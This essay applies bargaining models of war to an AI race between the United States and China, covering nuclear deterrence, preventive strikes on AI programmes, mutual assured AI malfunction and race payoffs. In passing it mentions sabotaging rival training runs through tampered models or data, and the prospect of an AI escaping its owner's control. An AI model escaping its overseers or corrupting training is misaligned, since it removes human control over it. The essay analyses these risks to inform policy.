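Nuclear states can still fight or coerce each other. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, he compares it to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. The side that is losing on the battlefield can always raise the bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is.

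If a government considers nuclear war 20 times as bad as giving way over Taiwan, it should accept up to a 5% risk of nuclear war before it backs down. A government that cared twice as much about Taiwan would accept up to 10%. More tanks or better drones would not change either limit, but a government that had them might still win the early battles and so force the other side to choose between giving way and raising the risk of nuclear war.

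By the same arithmetic, AI could shift bargaining power without making a disarming strike possible. If better missile defences and intelligence halved the damage a government expected from nuclear war, from 20 to 10, it would accept twice as much risk. Fearon expects the rival to respond by rebuilding its forces, and the historical record supports him. Until the rival had done so, though, the government with the better defences could push harder in a crisis.

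### Could the leader outspend or outrun its rival?

Fearon's argument depends on the weaker state being able to afford countermeasures and having time to build them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that it could afford them. Missile defence has put the defender at a disadvantage because an interceptor might cost $10 million and the missile it stops only $1 million. Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that a state with a large AI lead could cut its costs while its rival's stayed the same.

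That state could then afford satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and might make leaders less reluctant to attack. The weaker state could build more missiles, but the stronger state could counter each one for less than the missile cost to build.

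This is a serious challenge to Fearon, since many of his countermeasures work only if hiding is cheaper than finding. But Pimpale's figures don't quite support it. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls by a factor of 100, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys could then give the attacker the advantage again.

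A tenfold fall in costs is also a lot to expect. At two rocket launch companies that Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, overheads 21% to 22%, and making and delivering the products the other 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale expects some savings there too, because AI could do some of the engineering work and some components cost far more than their parts. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Even so, someone would have to build, test and launch all these systems, and the rival would see much of this.

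A sufficiently large technological jump might leave no time for that. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. Military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect themselves, but an AI that automated weapons research might put its owner years or decades ahead. Lalwani also accepts that a fast takeoff could change her conclusions about deterrence.

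A rapid shift in military power is difficult to rule out because nobody can list the weapons that a superintelligence might invent. Fearon objects that we cannot have a sensible discussion about policy if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. His point about production is more useful. AI could design a submarine detector overnight, but building a network of detectors across the oceans would take much longer. A rapid shift would therefore require AI to speed up factories, launches and military training as well as research, or to find a way of disarming a rival with very little new hardware. A cyberattack comes closest to meeting that second condition, but it is one of the hardest attacks to rely on.

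### Large or small, fast or slow

The disagreements look like this when we translate them into changes in the leading state's chance of winning:

| View | Size of the change in p | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfare and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Very large | Almost immediate |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Very large, even against a nuclear rival | Too fast for the rival to adapt |
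| Pimpale | Large, even against a nuclear rival | About a decade |
| CNAS | Uncertain, and possibly negative | Different for each channel |
| Fearon | Small when a nuclear state's survival is at stake, larger in limited conventional wars | Mostly slow |

On present evidence, Fearon is more convincing about wars for national survival. The case for a sudden decisive advantage assumes a takeoff that does not yet appear in the capability figures, and that industry could keep up with it. But a shift in power doesn't have to be decisive to cause a war. Suppose Washington and Beijing both expected a fight over Taiwan to stay conventional and to destroy only 10% of the value of what they were fighting over. If better targeting and cyberattacks were about to raise one side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, that 15-point shift would be well above the 11-point threshold, even if both sides' nuclear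 forces were completely secure.

The threshold would be much higher if the two governments took seriously the losing side's ability to raise the risk of nuclear war.

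## When a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A shift in power can provoke an attack only if the declining state sees it coming. The earlier examples of preventive war assumed that both governments knew when the balance of power would shift and by how much. In an AI race, the declining state will probably have to guess whether its rival is about to pull ahead, and the rival decides how much to build and how much to hide. Debs and Monteiro studied this combination of a hidden build-up and a coming shift in power.

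### Visible and hidden build-ups

Suppose B can spend 0.18 of the stake on an AI programme. Once finished, the programme would strengthen B enough to shift 0.3 of the stake from A to B in later bargaining. A can attack the programme before it is finished. An attack has an 80% chance of success, and A loses the equivalent of 0.06 of the stake by attacking, including the damage from any retaliation.

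If A can see everything B does, it will attack as soon as B starts, because an attack saves it 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average. B would then have only a 20% chance of gaining 0.3, which is worth 0.06 on average, less than the 0.18 it would have to spend. So B never starts, and A has no reason to attack. If the programme mattered so little that A would lose more by attacking than it saved, A would tolerate the programme. There is no war in either case, which is Debs and Monteiro's result for perfectly transparent investments.

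Now suppose A cannot see whether B is building. If A never attacked, B would build. If A always attacked, B would save its money and A would have no programme to attack. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. B builds with probability 0.25, which leaves A indifferent between attacking and not attacking. A attacks with probability 0.5, which gives B a 60% chance of finishing if it builds and makes the programme worth exactly what it costs. B therefore has no programme in three out of four attacks.

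This simplified version captures both temptations that Debs and Monteiro describe. B is tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

Mistaken attacks are more common when the programme would shift more of the stake. If it would shift 0.6 of the stake instead of 0.3, A attacks with probability 0.875 and B builds with probability 0.125. B builds less often because A is so ready to attack, so seven out of eight attacks are mistakes. The share of mistaken attacks also rises when A loses less by attacking, because A then needs less suspicion to justify an attack.

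If B is hiding nothing, it would like to prove this, but opening its data centres to inspectors would not rule out a secret advance in algorithms.

### Acting on a warning

A will usually have some intelligence about B. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that B has a secret programme close to success. A's intelligence agency raises the alarm in 80% of cases where such a programme exists, but also in 10% of cases where it doesn't.

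In 1,000 situations like this, B would have a programme in 100, and the agency would raise the alarm in 80 of them. It would also raise 90 false alarms in the other 900. So only 80 of its 170 alarms would be right, or 47%. A should attack if

(chance that the programme exists) × (chance that the attack works) × (loss prevented) > cost of attacking.

With a loss of 0.3 and a cost of 0.06, the decision depends heavily on how often the agency cries wolf:

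| False alarms when B has no programme | Chance that an alarm is right | An attack pays if its chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 23% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 18% | never |

In the second row, A may have good reason to attack even though it thinks B is probably innocent. Better intelligence would prevent many of these mistaken attacks, but it would also make A more willing to launch an attack that might fail.

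No agency has a record of predicting decisive breakthroughs in AI, so a government would have to guess its false alarm rate too. Officials who trusted their agency too much would think they were in the first row when they were in the third.

### How long to wait

A also has to decide when to attack. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models this decision. In the model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons over many periods, while its rival gets only imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The rival has to estimate whether a programme exists and how close it is to success.

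Suppose A is certain that B has a programme. If A attacks now, it loses 0.06 and still has a 20% chance of losing another 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.12. If A waits a year, there is a 20% chance that the programme will fail or that diplomats will end it, in which case A loses nothing. If B finishes within the year, A loses 0.3. If neither happens, A can still attack on the same terms. A therefore does better to wait if B's chance of finishing that year is below about 13%.

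A government could therefore tolerate a rival's programme for years and then attack suddenly without having changed its aims. It could also wait too long if it underestimated the rival's progress. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

Estimating how close a rival is to success would be even harder if AI began to speed up its own development. A programme that had a 2% chance of success one year might have a 40% chance the next. A government that knew this might attack early rather than rely on a warning that could come too late.

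### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision over nuclear programmes. The table lists some of the main cases in which they attacked a rival's programme or considered doing so.

| Programme | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
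| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered an attack but negotiated | North Korea froze plutonium production, then tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States and its allies invaded | They found no active nuclear programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor after the United States had declined to | Syria did not retaliate |
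| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium |

The attackers all chose weaker states that had no nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union and China, which were much larger, and North Korea, whose artillery could have devastated Seoul. An American attack on China's AI programme, or a Chinese attack on America's, would be riskier than anything in the table because each country has nuclear weapons that can reach the other.

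Doubts about whether an attack would work also mattered. In 1964 American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A raid planned on their assumption might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium. President Johnson and his advisers decided in September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

Two allies can also reach different decisions from similar evidence. In 2007 American intelligence agencies were confident that Syria was building a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush would not attack on that basis. Israel attacked because its loss in the formula above, if the suspicion was right, was far larger.

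The invasion of Iraq in 2003 comes closest to the mistaken attacks in the model. Saddam Hussein had given up his nuclear programme but did not cooperate fully with inspectors, partly because he wanted Iran to think that he might still have dangerous weapons. This made it harder for him to reassure the United States. A government that exaggerated its AI capabilities to impress one rival could similarly provoke an attack by another.

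The raid on Osirak destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq then worked on enriching uranium at sites that outsiders did not discover until after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about how much the bombing accelerated Iraq's efforts. But if an attack leads a state to hide its programme, its rival can no longer see the build-up, and later mistakes become more likely. An AI laboratory could hide its work after an attack by spreading it across many ordinary data centres.

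As with past shifts in power, the record mostly omits programmes that states never began because they feared an attack, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often the threat works.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

Some American analysts already want the government to prepare for such a decision. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told an online event that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to keep China from reaching AGI first. He included espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres among these measures, and said officials would have to consider whether strikes might lead to a general war.

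Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by two RAND researchers, examine what could create pressure for such an attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how effective different preventive strategies would be
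- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a later attempt by the rival to coerce them

The first three factors correspond roughly to the loss an attack would prevent, its chance of working and its cost. The fourth affects how much a shift in power matters. Britain would be very unlikely to fight to stop France from building a better AI system, because it doesn't expect France to use the added power against Britain.

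Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of an attack rises when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It rises further if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

They considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison about preventive "attacks" instead of preventive war. The change matters because a government might bomb a data centre hoping that its rival would not respond with war.

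In the bargaining model, the leading state may be more likely to attack, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind doesn't know whether it will be as powerful as people claim. The state that is behind would also have to attack a rival that might already be stronger. The leading state may be better able to find its rival's laboratories, disable them and defend itself afterwards, so its attack would be more likely to work and would bring it smaller losses.

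Suppose the leader would lose 0.3 of the stake if its monopoly ended, and the follower would lose 0.4 if its rival gained a monopoly. An attack by the follower has a 40% chance of working, so it would save 0.16 on average, less than the 0.2 the follower would lose by carrying it out. An attack by the leader has an 80% chance of working, so it would save 0.24 on average, more than the 0.1 the leader would lose by carrying it out. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only for the leader, even though the follower has more at stake.

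The finding also fits *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), in which Bas and Coe concluded that when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the technology's spread would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, though American leaders thought the monopoly would last longer than it did. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is a judgment based on scenarios, and nobody has an AGI monopoly to test it against.

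*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish notice of another RAND paper, covers the same two situations, one in which a government sees its competitor about to win the race and one in which it has won and faces challengers. A state that feared being attacked after losing the race would have a reason to act before its rival won. If China expected an American AGI monopoly to lead to attacks on its own laboratories, it would lose more by letting the United States gain that monopoly.

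### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat of attack might also prevent a race for dominance from starting. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their forecast that great powers will use force to stop any state from developing superintelligence alone, because they will fear for their survival if a rival succeeds.

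*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly drastic steps a state could take. It would begin with espionage to learn what to target. It could then turn to covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers could degrade the training so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI or escalate towards a wider conflict.

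As a claim about bargaining, MAIM puts AI in Debs and Monteiro's visible case. Each state can detect a bid for dominance and stop it at an acceptable cost, so neither state makes one. In the notation of the first example, B will stay out of the race if

(chance that A attacks) × (chance that the attack works) > 1 − (cost of the programme) / (gain from it).

If the programme costs 0.18 and would gain B 0.3, the left side has to be above 0.4. If it would gain B 0.9, the left side has to be above 0.8. The case for MAIM depends on superintelligence being an enormous prize, but the bigger the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be. Any other damage that B would suffer in an attack helps to deter B, but threatening more damage also makes retaliation more likely.

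Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their main objections. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He adds that a state may race anyway if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it.

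The steps short of bombing in *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answer the objection about credibility. A state could corrupt one important training run instead of bombing hundreds of buildings. It may not need to destroy the programme, since a delay of six months could be enough for the attacker to catch up. But the victim can start again. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Repeated sabotage would also give the victim more chances to find out who was responsible.

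Large data centres are also difficult to protect. In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that nobody can currently defend such buildings from hypersonic missiles. Burying them would raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and an underground site would be extremely hard to expand if the state later needed ten times as many chips.

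A harder problem is that AI development has no clear threshold for an attack. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line near the top of a picture of a bomb. The line stood for an amount of enriched uranium that inspectors could measure, and Iran stayed below it for the next few years. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew rapidly in 2026, but a Chinese general could not have identified a point at which to attack or checked the company's figures.

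Without an agreed threshold, B may not know which projects will provoke an attack, and A may be unable to convince B that holding back will keep it safe, so B has less reason to hold back. To make MAIM work, a government would have to announce what it would not tolerate, choose something its rival could control, and refrain from attacking as long as the rival complied.

MAIM might still deter a state from building one enormous and obvious superintelligence project. It is much less likely to work against gradual progress by several companies, or against a breakthrough in algorithms that needs little new hardware.

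### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, describes three ways to avert attacks in his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues. A state can protect its programme so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival benefits for leaving the programme alone.

According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash favour protection through dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This makes an attack less likely to work. If the chance of success falls from 80% to 15% in the first example, an attack saves A only 0.045, less than the 0.06 it costs. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare for a rival's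 AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

But protection takes time to build, and a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may do so before the work is finished. Israeli leaders feared losing that chance in 2012, when Iran was moving enrichment to Fordow, deep inside a mountain. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned of a "zone of immunity" in which Israel could no longer reach Iran's programme. This gave Israel an incentive to attack early, although it did not attack then.

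Hiding a programme, which Mueller also counts as protection, makes an attack harder to carry out but removes the transparency that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model. Dispersing data centres openly is probably safer, because the rival can see roughly how many chips there are and still be unable to destroy them all.

The threat of retaliation deters missile strikes best, since everyone would know who launched them. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Secrecy may also keep a conflict from growing. Israel did not publicly admit to bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid responding. So a covert attack is more tempting but may be less likely to lead to war.

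Patell and Guest argue that rewards and reassurance need not remove all of a rival's fears, because reducing those fears somewhat may be enough to prevent an attack.

### What leaders believe about AI

All these calculations depend on what leaders think AI can do. Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception and argues that stability depends on perception. In the first example, A attacks because it expects to lose 0.3 of the stake. If A would really have lost only 0.03, the attack was a mistake, but A would discover this only after attacking.

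Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for government advisers. If they convince leaders that AGI will transform the world, they may also convince them that a rival's programme is worth attacking. He does not suggest keeping leaders ignorant, and the model implies that doing so would be risky. Leaders who ignore AI for years and then suddenly become alarmed would have little time to check the evidence or negotiate. It would be safer for them to learn about AI early, along with the reasons to doubt that an attack would work.

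Rendall and colleagues suggest that in a race, the two governments could easily disagree about whose AI was stronger, and one of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Fears of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make both sides quicker to use force in a crisis. Public statements can add to these fears. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which officials in Beijing could take as evidence that Washington expects the race to be decisive.

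They think war is one of three risks a race would bring. Another is that the state that starts the race may lose it, since at most one side can win. The third is that humanity may lose control of AI altogether because competing states neglect safety.

A binding promise from B to be moderate would normally remove A's motive for a preventive war, but not if A thinks that B's AI may escape B's control. In that case, only evidence that the AI is safe, or a halt to the programme, would remove A's motive.

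The belief that a state would lose control of superintelligence could also help two rivals reach an agreement, if both held it. Neither would expect to gain by building it first, so neither would be giving up an advantage by stopping. The most dangerous combination is one government that fears losing control and another that thinks the danger is propaganda, because the second would carry on building and the first might conclude that it had to use force.

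## Whether a winner-take-all race leaves anything to divide

A government has most reason to attack a rival's AI programme if it thinks the race can have only one winner. The same belief supports a broader argument that the two states have nothing to negotiate about:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, so it gets everything and its rival gets nothing.
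2. The two states cannot share this advantage, and nothing could compensate the loser.
3. Every peaceful outcome therefore leaves one state with nothing, and that state would rather fight.

If the prize can't be divided, A's share in the bargaining model can only be 0 or 1. If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, which includes neither 0 nor 1. Whichever side would get nothing prefers to fight, because war has an expected value of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

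The conclusion doesn't follow if one side is weak enough. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, war would be worth −0.05 to B, so B would let A have the prize. An indivisible stake rules out a simple concession only when each side's chance of winning is greater than its cost of war.

Superintelligence probably would not give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear rival. In his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon adds that racing for unlimited powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. Even if superintelligence did bring a decisive advantage, the states may still be able to reach a deal.

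### Paying, trading and drawing lots

Fearon thought states could usually make a hard-to-divide stake divisible by adding something else to the deal, most simply money. European princes often bought and sold land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link disputes. For example, the United States might offer to limit arms sales to Taiwan if China accepted limits on its data centres.

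If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, the parties can still take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars between families. He accepts that governments often can't do the same. Probably nobody in 1870 suggested that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, because the idea would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. If so, the obstacle was domestic politics, since the throne itself could have changed hands every few years.

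Powell used the lottery to prove that an indivisible stake can never be a separate cause of war. War over such a stake is already a kind of lottery, which A wins with some probability and B wins otherwise. The two states could hold a draw with the same odds and skip the fighting. In our example, A would win the draw with probability 0.6, so the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3. Each state keeps the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting.

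The proof holds for any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated, as long as both states agree on the odds. It also covers leaders who enjoy gambling, whom Fearon had excluded by assumption, because the draw gives them the same gamble with smaller losses.

After the draw, whichever side loses will fight. If A wins, for example, B gets nothing by accepting the result and can expect 0.3 from a war. Powell compares this to two companies in a contract dispute, which would both rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial. Arbitration doesn't help them if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations for war instead of three. Lecture slides from 2023 published by MIT OpenCourseWare still list indivisible goods as an explanation alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

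In this simple model, the lottery fails in exactly the cases where the states need it. A state that would accept losing the draw would also have accepted getting nothing without one, so the two states could have settled anyway. The lottery can help only if something makes losing the draw different from giving in. An outside power might enforce the result, or each side might hand over some of its weapons before the draw.

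Powell is right about the logic, and the distinction matters in practice because negotiators could do nothing about an indivisible prize. If the problem is that the loser would break the deal, they can look for ways to prevent that.

### Technology, income and control

"Sharing superintelligence" could mean sharing the technology, the income from it, or control over its use.

The technology is easier to share than a province. If A gives B half a province, A has only half left. A trained AI model is a set of files, so A can give B a complete copy and keep its own, losing only its monopoly. But B has to believe that the copy is A's best model and that A hasn't tampered with it. A could instead let B use a model on A's computers, but A could then cut off access at any time.

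Income is easier still to divide, since money can be split into any amounts. In the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Brundage suggests offering early access to the commercial benefits of AI to states that follow agreed safety standards, and Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might persuade a rival not to attack.

But suppose A promises B 40% of the income if B lets A build superintelligence first. B prefers this offer to war now, which is worth only 0.3 to it. Once A has superintelligence, its chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and fighting is worth −0.05 to B. A can then stop paying, and B will be better off accepting that than fighting. This is the commitment problem created by any large shift in power. Paying B in advance would help only if A couldn't later take the payment back, and a state with a decisive advantage could take back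 almost anything.

Control is harder to divide. The two governments could agree that the system may act on important matters only if both approve, much as some safes need two keys. This is possible in principle but very hard to guarantee, because B would need to know that A had no second copy running without this restriction.

Only supremacy over the other state is indivisible by definition, because A and B cannot each impose their will on the other, but it is possible for neither to have it. Suppose each government values dominating the other at 1, being dominated at 0, and the present situation, in which both are independent, at 0.7. If they race and A has a 60% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If neither builds superintelligence, each gets 0.7. A government that fears subjugation more than it wants supremacy should prefer not to build superintelligence, provided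 it can be sure that its rival will not build it either.

MAIM, the system of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is meant to keep anyone from winning the race. The argument that a winner-take-all race leaves nothing to settle does not cover this possibility, because it assumes that somebody must win.

### Stakes that people refuse to divide

Some political scientists think that Fearon and Powell dismiss indivisibility too quickly. Ron Hassner studies sacred places, which the people fighting over them often consider indivisible. In *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, Dumper borrows Hassner's word "non-fungible" to explain why a mosque or a synagogue in Jerusalem isn't like farmland or a mineral deposit, which the parties could exchange or pay for. Hassner also argues that people come to see ordinary territory as indivisible when a dispute over it lasts long enough. Monica Duffy Toft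 explains ethnic wars similarly. A group may regard its homeland as part of its identity, while the government may fear that letting one region go will make others want to leave.

Powell replies that such beliefs may make states bargain harder, but that a lottery would still be better for both sides than a war with the same odds. That is true if people care only about who gets the prize and what is lost in the fighting. But a believer may think it wrong to gamble with a holy place at all, even if his side wins.

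If the disgrace of agreeing to draw lots is a loss of s to A, the lottery is worth p − s to A and war is worth p − cA, so A prefers the lottery only if s is less than cA. If cA is 0.1 and s is 0.15, A fights. Powell's proof must therefore assume that a peaceful procedure is less painful than a war. This is usually reasonable, but people in a dispute over sacred land may deny it.

These beliefs can change. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion and is more hopeful about such conflicts than Hassner's work. Stacie Goddard puts more weight on politics. In a guest post promoting her book, which Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes, she calls indivisible territory "a social construct" and includes Taiwan among her examples. She argues that politicians choose their justifications for a claim to gain an advantage in negotiations,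 but may then be stuck with them. If those justifications leave no room to recognise the other side's claim, the territory becomes indivisible even though nobody intended it.

Goddard's argument applies easily to AI. A government that describes its lead in AI as good for business can trade some of that lead for other benefits. But if it has spent years telling the public that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead, any deal that lets the rival catch up will look like surrender.

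A government might also believe that coming second would mean losing its sovereignty. It could then refuse compensation even if it held nothing sacred, because money is no use to a government that no longer makes its own decisions. Powell's lottery is still better than a war with the same odds, but its result would be especially hard to enforce. If B thinks the harm from war would equal only 2% of the stake's value, it will fight rather than accept losing the lottery whenever its chance of winning the war is above 2%.

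In an AI race, if A and B drew lots and B lost, B would also have time to break the deal. Until A finished building its AI, B could attack A's laboratories or secretly continue its own programme. After that, B might be helpless, but A would no longer need to keep any promise to B.

### What the race models assume

Game theorists often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had rushed. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the value the modeller assigns to second place.

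The clearest example is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In its model, two countries each choose a careful approach to AGI or a fast one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives F. The other receives S, which is smaller but still more than zero because the second country can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one rushes, the careful country's chance falls to y. If either rushes, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

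Suppose both countries are being careful and one considers rushing. Its chance of coming first would rise from 0.5 to 1 − y, and the risk would cost it c. It gains by rushing if

(0.5 − y)(F − S) > c.

When this condition holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When the left side is smaller than c, it is a coordination game. Neither country wants to rush first, but if one does, the other should too, since it bears the risk either way. Both caution and haste are therefore stable, and the countries need only settle on the better one.

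Let F be 10, y be 0.25 and c be 1. The table gives the average payoffs for a low and a high value of second place:

| | Second place worth 2 | Second place worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 8.5 each |
| Only one rushes | 7 for the one that rushes, 3 for the other | 8.25 for the one that rushes, 6.75 for the other |
| Both rush | 5 each | 7.5 each |

The two columns assume the same technology and the same danger, but differ in the value of second place. Rushing alone raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7 when second place is worth 2, but lowers it from 8.5 to 8.25 when second place is worth 7.

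If we stretch the model to cover a loss of sovereignty by setting S at −20, rushing alone improves a country's prospects by 7.5 before we subtract the risk. Caution would then be stable only if both countries believed a catastrophe would be more than seven times as bad as the one in the table.

The countries in this model can't pay each other, so we can't use it to determine whether the prize is divisible. If they could, a fairly small payment would change the result. Suppose second place is worth 2, and the winner must pay the loser 2.5. First place is then worth 7.5 and second place 4.5. Rushing alone would bring an extra 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the risk of 1, so neither country wants to start. As before, the difficulty is making the winner pay.

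Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the payoffs the same way, but note that this may be wrong. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, while China may care more about putting models to wide use. A country that profits mainly from using AI should mind coming second less. But if Washington thinks second place is worth 2 and Beijing thinks it is worth 7, Washington will rush regardless of what Beijing does. Beijing's best reply is to rush too, so a race starts even if only one government believes the winner takes all.

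They also study a race that lasts many rounds. Let r be the chance that a round passes without anyone reaching AGI. If each country sticks to one approach throughout, caution is stable when the yearly benefit of being careful together, compared with rushing alone, is greater than

((1 − r) / r) × ((0.5 − y)(F − S) − c).

With second place worth 2, the last bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, being careful has to bring in only about 0.11 more a year than rushing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring in more than 1 extra. Two rivals might therefore hold back for years, then start to rush as AGI seems to get close. The model doesn't establish whether caution brings in more in the meantime, and it may not for a company that sells more by releasing products sooner.

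In another RAND model, by Root, repeated rounds make competition worse. Both countries in the basic game would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does. "Wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike also worsen the competition. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Since two models from the same organisation give conflicting results about whether repetition helps, neither should count as evidence of what the United States and China will do.

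Both leave room for cooperation when the shared danger is large enough. The RAND model with the two prizes suggests that making second place less frightening could also lead to cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make the United States more resilient, whoever is ahead, would make second place less frightening for that country without needing its rival's agreement.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

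American officials often talk as if second place were worth very little. On 13 September 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help deal with the technology's risks. In the RAND model, that would make c smaller for a country that comes first and rushing even more attractive.

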